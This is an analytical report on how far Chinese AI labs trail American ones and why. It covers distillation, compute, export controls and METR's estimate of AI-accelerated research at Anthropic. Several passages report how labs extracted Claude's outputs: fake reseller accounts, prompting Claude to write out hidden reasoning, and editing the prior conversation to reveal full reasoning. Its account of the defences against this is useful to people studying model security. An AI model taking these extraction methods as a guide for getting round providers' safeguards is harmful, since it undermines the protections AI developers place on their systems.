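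The evidence on whether followers are becoming more closed is mixed. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Alibaba was moving further towards closed releases, having kept its best models closed since mid-2024. Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation of models closed at first and to offer open versions "eventually". Baidu had moved the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, partly because of DeepSeek's example. These decisions affect what leaders can learn from followers more than what followers can learn from leaders.

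Hiring probably spreads knowledge more evenly among American labs than between America and China. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, perhaps partly for the money, so their knowledge tends to stay in America too. Many of the leading American labs are also in the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers can easily change jobs or exchange ideas. This movement of people and ideas should keep leads among American labs short whether or not AI is speeding up their research.

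However, hiring knowledgeable people is not always enough to catch the leaders, even for a lab with the chips to support them. Meta recruited heavily for its new Superintelligence Labs in 2025 and, unlike most followers, had plenty of computing power. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the results were still to come. By late 2026 Meta was still not among the top three, though it might have been further behind without the new people.

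## Followers that use the leader's models

The leaders sell access to most of their models. A follower can train its own model on the answers these models give, which is called distillation. Its researchers can also use a leader's model to write code, build practice tasks and monitor training runs.

In the simple model above, distillation raises the catch-up rate *k*, so it helps the follower less as the gap closes. A research assistant raises *b*, the follower's own rate of progress, and would help just as much if the follower had already caught up. The leader uses the same assistant, so its own rate, *a*, rises too. Distillation therefore shortens the lead, while an assistant that everybody uses speeds up both sides and may leave the lag about the same.

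### How distillation works

In the original technique, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next word. A competitor usually gets only the teacher's finished text, so it sends the teacher many prompts in the subjects where it wants to improve and trains its own model to reproduce the good answers. Competitors most want the reasoning that the teacher writes before it answers. A teacher can also write practice tasks for the student or grade the student's attempts at them.

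DeepSeek tried this with its own model, DeepSeek-R1, as the teacher. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly four billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives the results that Epoch AI compares. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
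| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of hard multiple-choice science questions with four options each. On MATH, the student with 14 billion parameters scored about three points below its teacher. On GPQA, it scored twelve points below, and the smallest student scored only nine points above chance.

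How much computing power this saves depends on the test. Epoch AI finds that the Qwen students needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less than those with the same MATH score. It doubts both figures because the large gap between them suggests that the savings are partly specific to each test.

Epoch AI therefore looked for student models that matched or nearly matched their teachers or rivals on many tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. But distillation was only one step in its training, so it could have reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. People preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. Savings in tokens and parameters aren't directly comparable, and neither converts precisely into a saving in compute. From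 this patchy evidence, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

Distillation has limits even for a follower with unrestricted access to the leader's models. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its broad range of skills. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in general use, so test scores could overstate followers' abilities. OpenAI's mini models, for instance, are often weak at recalling facts.

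A follower also has to do its own reinforcement learning, which means building practice environments and paying for the training. Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites on this point, says that reasoning well across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale trial and error, which answers from the leader's model can't fully replace.

### Anthropic's disclosures

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude through more than 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the labs got access through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One reseller had more than 20,000 accounts at a time.

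The labs mostly wanted Claude's skills in coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It also had Claude grade answers against a checklist, to use the grades as rewards in training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A follower can evidently start copying a new model almost as soon as it is released, although training on its outputs takes longer.

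A second disclosure followed in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports further campaigns by seven Chinese labs.

| Lab | Exchanges (February disclosure) | Exchanges (September disclosure) | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
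| Zhipu | none reported | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none reported | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | none reported | no count | |

Some of the methods were new. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. The customers thought they were using Kimi, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company.

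The September totals were about twelve times the February totals, but the ratio is a poor measure of growth because the periods differ and Anthropic had strengthened its detection since February. The count for Alibaba alone also depends heavily on the period. In June, Anthropic accused the company of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

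Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said American officials' claims of industrial-scale distillation have no factual or legal basis.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions, which rest on account data such as internet addresses and payment methods. Anthropic also competes with these labs and supports the chip controls that their success seems to undermine. Still, Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the campaigns. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, and Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* describes an investigation of more than 300 documents that reached a similar conclusion. Analysts who compare which words each model overuses have also concluded that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight this method deserves,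 and has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might contain DeepSeek's data.

A count of exchanges doesn't measure how much a follower learned from them. Between May and July, Alibaba took more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet Moonshot had the best Chinese model in both July and December. DeepSeek's total in February was only 150,000 exchanges. At the rate of about 10,000 tokens per exchange that Lambert suggested for MiniMax, that comes to about 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek had used to train the Qwen students.

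### How much of the lead distillation hides

Anthropic takes the strongest view, saying in February that the rapid progress of Chinese labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities from American models. Epoch AI considers distillation the most compelling explanation of how labs with little compute keep up, though only a partial one. Lambert thought the data MiniMax obtained, perhaps 100 billion tokens, could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training.

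Lambert discussed the subject again in September with Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team. Their conversation, Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, includes a chapter on whether distillation explains the gap. Lambert's main takeaway from the whole discussion was how uncertain they both were about where AI is heading.

Others think distillation may eventually hold followers back. Stenlund (2026), in *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller* (roughly, "China has become dependent on copying American AI models"), reports experts' view that the method narrows the gap but may keep China from reaching the frontier. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has warned that using it may harm China. In the simple model, this would mean that distillation raises *k* now but lowers *b* later, because a lab that copies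 gets less practice at making discoveries.

A rough calculation turns Epoch AI's guess about compute into months. If the compute in the largest training runs triples each year (Kwa's estimate for labs' compute in general) and accounts for a third of AI progress (Redwood Research's guess), then tripling compute adds about four months of progress. Distillation that cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three would therefore shorten its lag by about four months, and a factor of five would shorten it by nearly six. Kimi K3's lag in July was 4.4 months, so without distillation it could have been about twice as long.

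A comparison between open-weight developers gives a smaller figure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index to compare the best open-weight models of December 3 with earlier closed ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot, but it would have more to lose from covertly distilling an American competitor's models. If distillation explains the whole difference, it shortens the lag by about three months. That is a strong assumption, because Moonshot may simply be better at making language models.

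In the simple model, the effect of blocking distillation depends heavily on how much of the catch-up rate distillation provides. The lag is 4.8 months in the base case. Blocking distillation would eventually lengthen it to 6.4 months if distillation provides a quarter of the catch-up rate, 9.6 months if it provides half, and 19.2 months if it provides three-quarters.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, approach the problem from another direction. They want to know whether China would catch up if American labs slowed down to work on safety, and they divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, spying, returning researchers, purchased reinforcement learning environments and the help that Chinese researchers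 get from American models. They think distillation deserves particular attention, because it may matter a great deal and is comparatively fixable.

This division is more useful than the size of the lead for predicting what a slowdown would do. Three pairs of values earlier all gave a steady gap of 6 points. If the leader stopped improving and all copying ended, a follower with *b* = 12 would close that gap in six months, one with *b* = 9 in eight months, and one with *b* = 3 in two years.

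The division is less suited to the question of research speed because the US-derived part includes both effects described at the start of this section. Distillation belongs in *k*, while smuggled chips, purchased environments and help from American models belong in *b*. Cutting off either distillation or smuggled chips would lengthen the lead, but only losing the chips would slow the follower's own research.

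### Blocking distillation

A leader that wants to stop distillation can withhold its best model or make the models it sells harder to copy. Withholding seems to work, since Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. But the more a leader withholds, the less it can earn from its best models.

Anthropic has also made its public models harder to copy. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates from early evidence that the amount of harvested data fell by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as counting "reasoning tokens", so the number of ordinary answers harvested may have fallen by less.

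The defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning. Customers see only a summary of it, and accounts opened after August 31, 2026 cannot edit the conversation that precedes it, which had been a common way to make Claude reveal the full text. Xu Chao (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (roughly, "Anthropic reports progress against distillation"), describes a test of how much more a model gains from the full reasoning than from summaries. A model that Anthropic trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, compared with 71.8% when the training data contained only summaries.

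That difference of nearly nine points is what the student gained from seeing the full reasoning rather than only summaries. Measuring the total benefit of distillation would require the same student's score without any help from Claude. The student that saw only summaries still did well, so hiding the reasoning may slow copying but not stop it.

Followers may also still be getting large amounts of data. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 trillion tokens. Losing 99% of them would still leave 15 billion, almost four times as many as DeepSeek used to train the Qwen students. This comparison overstates the value of the remaining tokens, because DeepSeek chose its examples carefully and had R1's complete reasoning. Even so, cutting a follower's data by 99% could reduce what it learns by less than that.

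Followers can also switch to copying a different model. Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, the strongest model on general sale. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up because of the model's safeguards and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model. According to Xu, Anthropic reports turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and warns that one company's defences achieve little if distillers can move to a less protected model. That gives every other leader a commercial reason not to act against distillation.

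If the defences hold and other leaders adopt them, the lead should grow even if nobody's research speed changes. Suppose the catch-up rate halves overnight in the base case. The lag rises from 4.8 months to 5.9 after half a year and 6.7 after a full year, eventually approaching 9.6. An observer unaware of the defences could easily conclude that the leader's research had sped up.

Withholding models also delays followers' copying and so lengthens the real lead, but public scores don't show this until the leader releases them.

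### The leader's model as a research assistant

Followers in the United States and allied countries can buy nearly everything the leaders sell. Chinese labs can't buy Claude legally, but some have used it for research. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude for work on reinforcement learning environments, systems for developing models and research on model architecture. SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. Zhipu used it to write training tasks with solutions and tests, filter data and judge the outputs of Zhipu's models.

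Zhipu's use of Claude shows that copying and research help can be hard to separate. When Claude judges another model's outputs, some of its standards pass into that model, as they would in distillation, but Claude is also doing work that Zhipu's staff would otherwise have to do. Helping with architecture research is a clearer case of a follower using the leader's model to speed up its own work. Nobody has published an estimate of how much any of this sped up Chinese research.

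Access through fake accounts is also unreliable. According to Xu, Anthropic has closed some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack. A lab collecting training data may be able to tolerate this, since it can start again from another account, but it is a worse problem for a researcher whose assistant is halfway through a week-long experiment.

Chinese labs are also trying to automate research with their own models. Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo, told a technology forum in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year. She said developers had begun to see an "implementable and actionable path" to it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). Her remarks show what Xiaomi is aiming for, but not how much progress it has made.

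Chinese labs should be able to get considerable help from their own models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights have been public since November 4, so any lab with enough chips can run it without asking an American company. On December 3 it matched a Claude model released three months earlier, by Raschka's measure. Its top score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is also relevant, because running experiments involves a lot of command-line work.

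The leaders' own staff have an even longer head start, because they use models before anyone can buy them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview three and a half months before the public got a comparable model. If that delay is typical, researchers at a lab that relies on open-weight models get an assistant about six and a half months after Anthropic's staff had a comparable one. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, adds that the head start gives people inside a lab time to learn how to assign tasks to a new model and when to step in.

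Followers may find the cost a bigger obstacle than the delay. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the company's list prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000, according to Mink. A follower that matched the median at those prices would spend about $150,000 per researcher over 250 working days a year, which is in the middle of the range Epoch AI gives for a junior researcher's pay at DeepSeek. Matching the heaviest users would cost more than $1.75 million per researcher. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, since it doesn't pay itself a profit margin.

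A lab that runs an open-weight model avoids the list price but uses chips it could have used for experiments. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts American AI compute at nine times China's and argues that this will increasingly become an advantage in research speed as AI systems make up more of the researchers. A Chinese lab that uses Claude through a reseller is in effect using American chips for work its research staff would otherwise do, but it still needs its own chips for experiments.

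When followers can buy the same AI help as the leader and afford as much of it, even a large speed-up barely changes the lag, and a head start for the leader makes little difference. Suppose a new AI assistant doubles the research speed of any lab that uses it. In the base case, the leader starts using it immediately and sells it to the follower three and a half months later. The lag falls from 4.8 months to about four, then returns to 4.8. It would end up longer only if the follower could afford less help than the leader.

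Top American labs have nearly equal help from AI. Chinese labs have weaker assistants and can run fewer of them, so if AI speeds up American research, their lag should grow somewhat. But the defences against distillation would also lengthen the lag at about the same time. Chinese models released in autumn 2026 could still draw on data collected before the strictest limits, so the defences will probably have their main effect on the models of 2027. If the next Chinese models fall further behind while the American frontier keeps advancing at its usual pace, lost access to American models would be a likelier cause than faster American research.

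## Differences in computing power

A lab can also pull ahead by getting more chips, which is probably the strongest of the ordinary explanations for a growing lead. In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that compute matters more than anything else in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. The effect of having more chips is also hard to separate from the effect of AI assistance, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on.

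### Who has the chips

Labs use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert chip counts into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) bases the conversion on how many simple 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 of Nvidia's H100s. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates the totals from electric power, spending and what it knows about large data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025.

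| Lab | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

This order doesn't match the ranking of the labs' models a year later. Anthropic leads the Intelligence Index with about two-thirds of the compute OpenAI had, while Meta is well behind with nearly as much compute as Anthropic.

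These totals are also growing quickly. OpenAI's grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Chinese labs have far less computing power than American ones. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. At the end of that year, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, and their share was falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

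Counts of the chips that Chinese companies own leave out those they rent abroad. One rough forecast is that China will acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, with a range from 150,000 to 600,000. A single campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Texas will hold about as many. But ByteDance alone may have access to about 250,000 more in a rented cluster in Southeast Asia, so a count of chips inside China could miss a large part of what Chinese labs use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses compute until something like a know-your-customer scheme is in place.

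### Most of it goes to experiments

The final training run, which produces the finished model, takes a small share of a lab's research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share for three companies over periods of about a year. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and 9.6% of it went to final training runs. Zhipu spent 12.3% of its $216 million on them, and MiniMax spent 22.6% of its $141 million. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

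Followers that learn from the leader should be able to skip some experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Zhipu doesn't. Even MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, although Denain and Wu treat that figure as a lower bound. Three companies are too few to test the prediction conclusively, but none of these results suggest that a lab short of chips can avoid most of the experimenting.

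### How compute and AI assistance combine

More compute produces progress even without AI assistance, because a lab can train larger models and test more ideas. It also makes AI assistance more valuable, because an AI's ideas are worth little until somebody tests them, and a lab with more compute can test more of them.

Redwood Research's formula for algorithmic research, L^0.55 × C^0.45, shows how large this interaction between staff speed (L) and compute for experiments (C) could be. Suppose a small lab without AI assistance gains four points a year from better algorithms. The table shows how that gain changes with ten times the compute, AI that triples its staff's speed, or both.

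| | No AI assistance | AI triples staff speed |
|---|---|---|
| Original compute | 4.0 points a year | 7.3 points a year |
| Ten times the compute | 11.3 points a year | 20.6 points a year |

Compute alone adds 7.3 points a year and AI alone adds 3.3, but together they add 16.6, which is six more than the sum of their separate effects. Those six points arise only when both are present, so an analyst can't isolate the effect of AI by subtracting the effect of compute from the total.

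Comparing ratios would solve this problem if AI helped every lab equally. In the table, AI multiplies progress by 1.83 with or without the additional chips. But a lab with more chips can run more copies of the same model, or give each copy more computing time. AI might triple the speed of staff at the lab with ten times the compute, but make staff at the small lab only 1.5 times as fast. The small lab would then gain five points a year, and the large one would still gain 20.6. The difference between them would be 15.6 points, compared with 7.3 without AI.

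In the extreme case, AI systems do all the research. The number of researchers then depends on compute, as the number of experiments does, so the two exponents in the formula add up to one. A tenfold advantage in compute would make algorithmic research ten times as fast, compared with 2.8 times when both labs rely on equally good human staff. Ten is probably too high, because Redwood's formula is about faster workers, and adding workers helps less than speeding them up. But any figure above 2.8 would widen the lead even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

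Eth and Davidson expect that a lab that fully automated AI research could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. A fixed stock of chips would limit how many experiments these AI researchers could run in parallel, but better algorithms would ease that limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. For example, the compute needed to run image-recognition systems at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017.

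Counting H100-equivalents may understate how many AI researchers a lab can run. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. Two labs with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore differ considerably in how much AI assistance they can run.

### When the supply of chips changes

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the controls unevenly since then, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. A rule in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to stop this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

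According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

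This threshold is low for companies competing with labs that use more than a million H100-equivalents. Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. One source said American labs' defences against distillation had contributed to the delay, and the new rule could push the release into 2027.

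Longer intervals between a follower's releases would widen the measured lead even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last one. A follower's lag grows between releases, so its average lag is the lag at release plus half the interval. If Moonshot's interval went from six months to twelve, its average lag would grow by three months.

The gap in points would behave similarly. Suppose Moonshot releases a model five points behind an American frontier that rises 15 points a year. The gap passes ten points after four months. It will have been above ten for two months if Moonshot's next model comes at six months, but for eight months if the model comes at twelve. Eight months would pass the half-year test for an unusual lead, even if the speed of American research hadn't changed. Other Chinese labs could narrow the gap in the meantime, but their gaps would also stay wide for longer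 if they released models less often.

The rule can't explain much of the wide lead in early December 2026, because that lead opened before the rule had time to slow anyone's training. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence, so the rule's main effects should appear in 2027, when the defences against distillation will also be taking effect.

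High demand can also leave a lab short of compute. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reported that Moonshot stopped taking new Kimi subscriptions in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its compute. A lab in that position has to choose between serving customers and running experiments. OpenAI, which had far more compute than Moonshot, split it about evenly between the two in 2025.

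The leading labs' supply of compute can also jump. SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier labs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, so a lab with enough money may be able to get a lot more fairly quickly. If its lead then grew, outsiders might attribute the growth to AI speeding up its research rather than to the added compute.

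### Correcting the lead for compute

One way to correct for compute is to divide a model's score into a part that its training compute explains and a part that it doesn't:

score = *k* × log₁₀(training compute) + *b*.

Here *k* is the number of points gained from ten times the compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms, the data and everything else. The compute-adjusted lead is the leader's *b* minus the follower's.

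Redwood Research's guess that a third of progress comes from larger training runs gives a rough value for *k*. If the frontier rises 15 ECI points a year while training compute triples, then tripling compute adds five points and multiplying it by ten adds about 10.5.

DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 show how much the correction can matter. In January 2025, R1 was three points behind o1 on the ECI, but Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek had used about a tenth of the training compute. The estimate for o1 is speculative, but if it is about right, subtracting 10.5 points from o1's lead puts R1 7.5 points ahead, and R1 is ahead for any *k* above 3.

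The adjusted lead measures how efficiently each lab built its model, including any efficiency it gained by learning from others. So this result doesn't mean that DeepSeek was better or faster at research. DeepSeek knew that reasoning models worked because OpenAI had already released one. Distillation also saves a follower compute, which raises its *b*.

Correcting for computing power can also make the follower look further behind. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 infers from remarks by the head of the coding company Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 has around 1.5 trillion. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on most of the tests Moonshot chose, but it may have needed nearly twice as many parameters to do so. scaling01 thinks the measured gap understates the American lead because it doesn't account for model size, reasoning efficiency or the number of copies each country could run.

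The result also depends on which kind of compute one counts. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute in Denain and Wu's figures, but only about 15 times as much on final training runs. Compute for final training runs is easier to estimate, at least for open-weight models. Research compute is the better measure here because it includes the experiments that AI assistance is supposed to multiply.

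Comparing rates of progress avoids some of these problems. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 18.1 ECI points a year, or 25 with Mythos Preview included, and OpenAI 14.3. Anthropic's compute was also growing faster. By Redwood's figures, quadrupling compute in a year instead of tripling it adds about two points, 1.3 from larger training runs and 0.7 from more experiments. Faster compute growth would then explain about half of the gap between the two companies' rates without Mythos Preview, and about a fifth with it.

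Anthropic also had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, which by the same formula should have made its algorithmic research about 16% slower. So something other than compute was probably helping Anthropic. AI assistance could explain this, but so could better staff, better choices about what to work on or a different release schedule. The spending figures are also only an indirect measure of compute, since the two companies pay different prices for different hardware.

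### How fast followers come to need less compute

A follower with fewer chips can wait until better methods make it possible to reproduce the leader's old results with less computing power. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the rate at which the training compute needed for a given capability falls. The usual estimate, from models trained between 2012 and 2023, is that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, but the estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

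A later analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 found a much faster rate. For each of several thresholds on the Intelligence Index, such as 20, 25 and 30 points, it identified the models that reached the threshold with less training compute than any earlier model that had done so. A line fitted to those models for each threshold shows how fast the required compute fell. The average across the lines, with more weight on thresholds that had better data, was a fall of about 60-fold a year. The median was 16-fold.

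Critics objected that the result depends too much on which models are included. They argued that some companies had compensated for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, as xAI did with Grok 3. If such a model is the first to reach a threshold, the next model to reach it will look like a huge advance in efficiency. The slopes also varied widely, and with only the most reliable compute estimates, they ranged from almost no improvement to a 19,000-fold fall in required compute each year.

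The analyst recalculated without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another model that critics had singled out. The weighted average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The main critic conceded that Llama had mattered less than he had thought, and agreed that threefold was too low. Their forecasts for the following year were roughly 13-fold and 20-fold, closer than their argument suggested. But the analyst's 80% range ran from twofold to 200-fold, so the objection about reliability still stands.

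Even the moderate figures make a large difference to a compute-adjusted lead. Suppose a follower trains with a tenth of the leader's compute and matches the leader's score 4.4 months later, which was Kimi K3's lag in July 2026. The table compares that 4.4-month lag with the time catch-up progress would normally take to make up for the missing compute.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Normal time to make up a tenfold shortage | Follower's time saved |
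|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 21 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 5.6 months |
| 60-fold | 6.7 months | 2.3 months |

The follower's efficiency appears almost two years ahead of the trend under the threefold rate, but only slightly ahead under the 60-fold rate. Every row uses the same scores and chips, so estimating the compute-adjusted lead requires knowing the rate of catch-up progress.

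Catch-up progress also includes copying and distillation, so it doesn't measure the speed of research at the frontier. If AI did speed up the discovery of better methods and those methods spread, a shortage of chips would set followers back by less time. A rise in the rate of progress from threefold to 16-fold would cut the delay from a tenfold shortage by more than half. The leader could then be fewer months ahead, even with ten times its followers' compute.

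## The lead compared with evidence from inside the labs

Until the autumn of 2026, nobody could check the lead against a separate estimate of how much a lab's research had sped up. METR has since published one for Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released weaker evidence. If the lead is a reliable measure of research speedup, Anthropic should have gained on its rivals by about as much as METR's estimate implies.

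### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided its models at no charge. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

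METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and puts the current trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

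Other ways of analysing the scores gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.9 could still be right. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes its newest models hard to score.

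Readers cannot settle this themselves, because the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently worries about knowledge spreading to competitors, which is also what keeps leads short. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version would not have settled the question either.

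Some details of the process also affect how much to trust the result. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that the findings came out shortly before Anthropic's share sale. Donations fund METR, but it needs the labs' goodwill to get access, and it acknowledges that it could lose some of that goodwill by criticizing redactions.

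### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Working on its own, AI was not yet producing major advances in the core of model training, although the researchers METR spoke to saw "signs of life".

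Comparing the 80% with other estimates of research speed-up requires converting it to a multiplier. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9 times that rate. If AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.18 times the old rate without AI, so AI multiplied its progress by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. Starting from 1.4 instead of 1.9 gives about 1.3.

Any such split is hard to verify. METR (2026) had written in July that measuring AI's contribution to progress also requires estimating the contributions of human research and training compute. It added that capability trends lag behind the research, because a gain appears in them only once a finished model has it. METR's reasons for the 80% figure are redacted.

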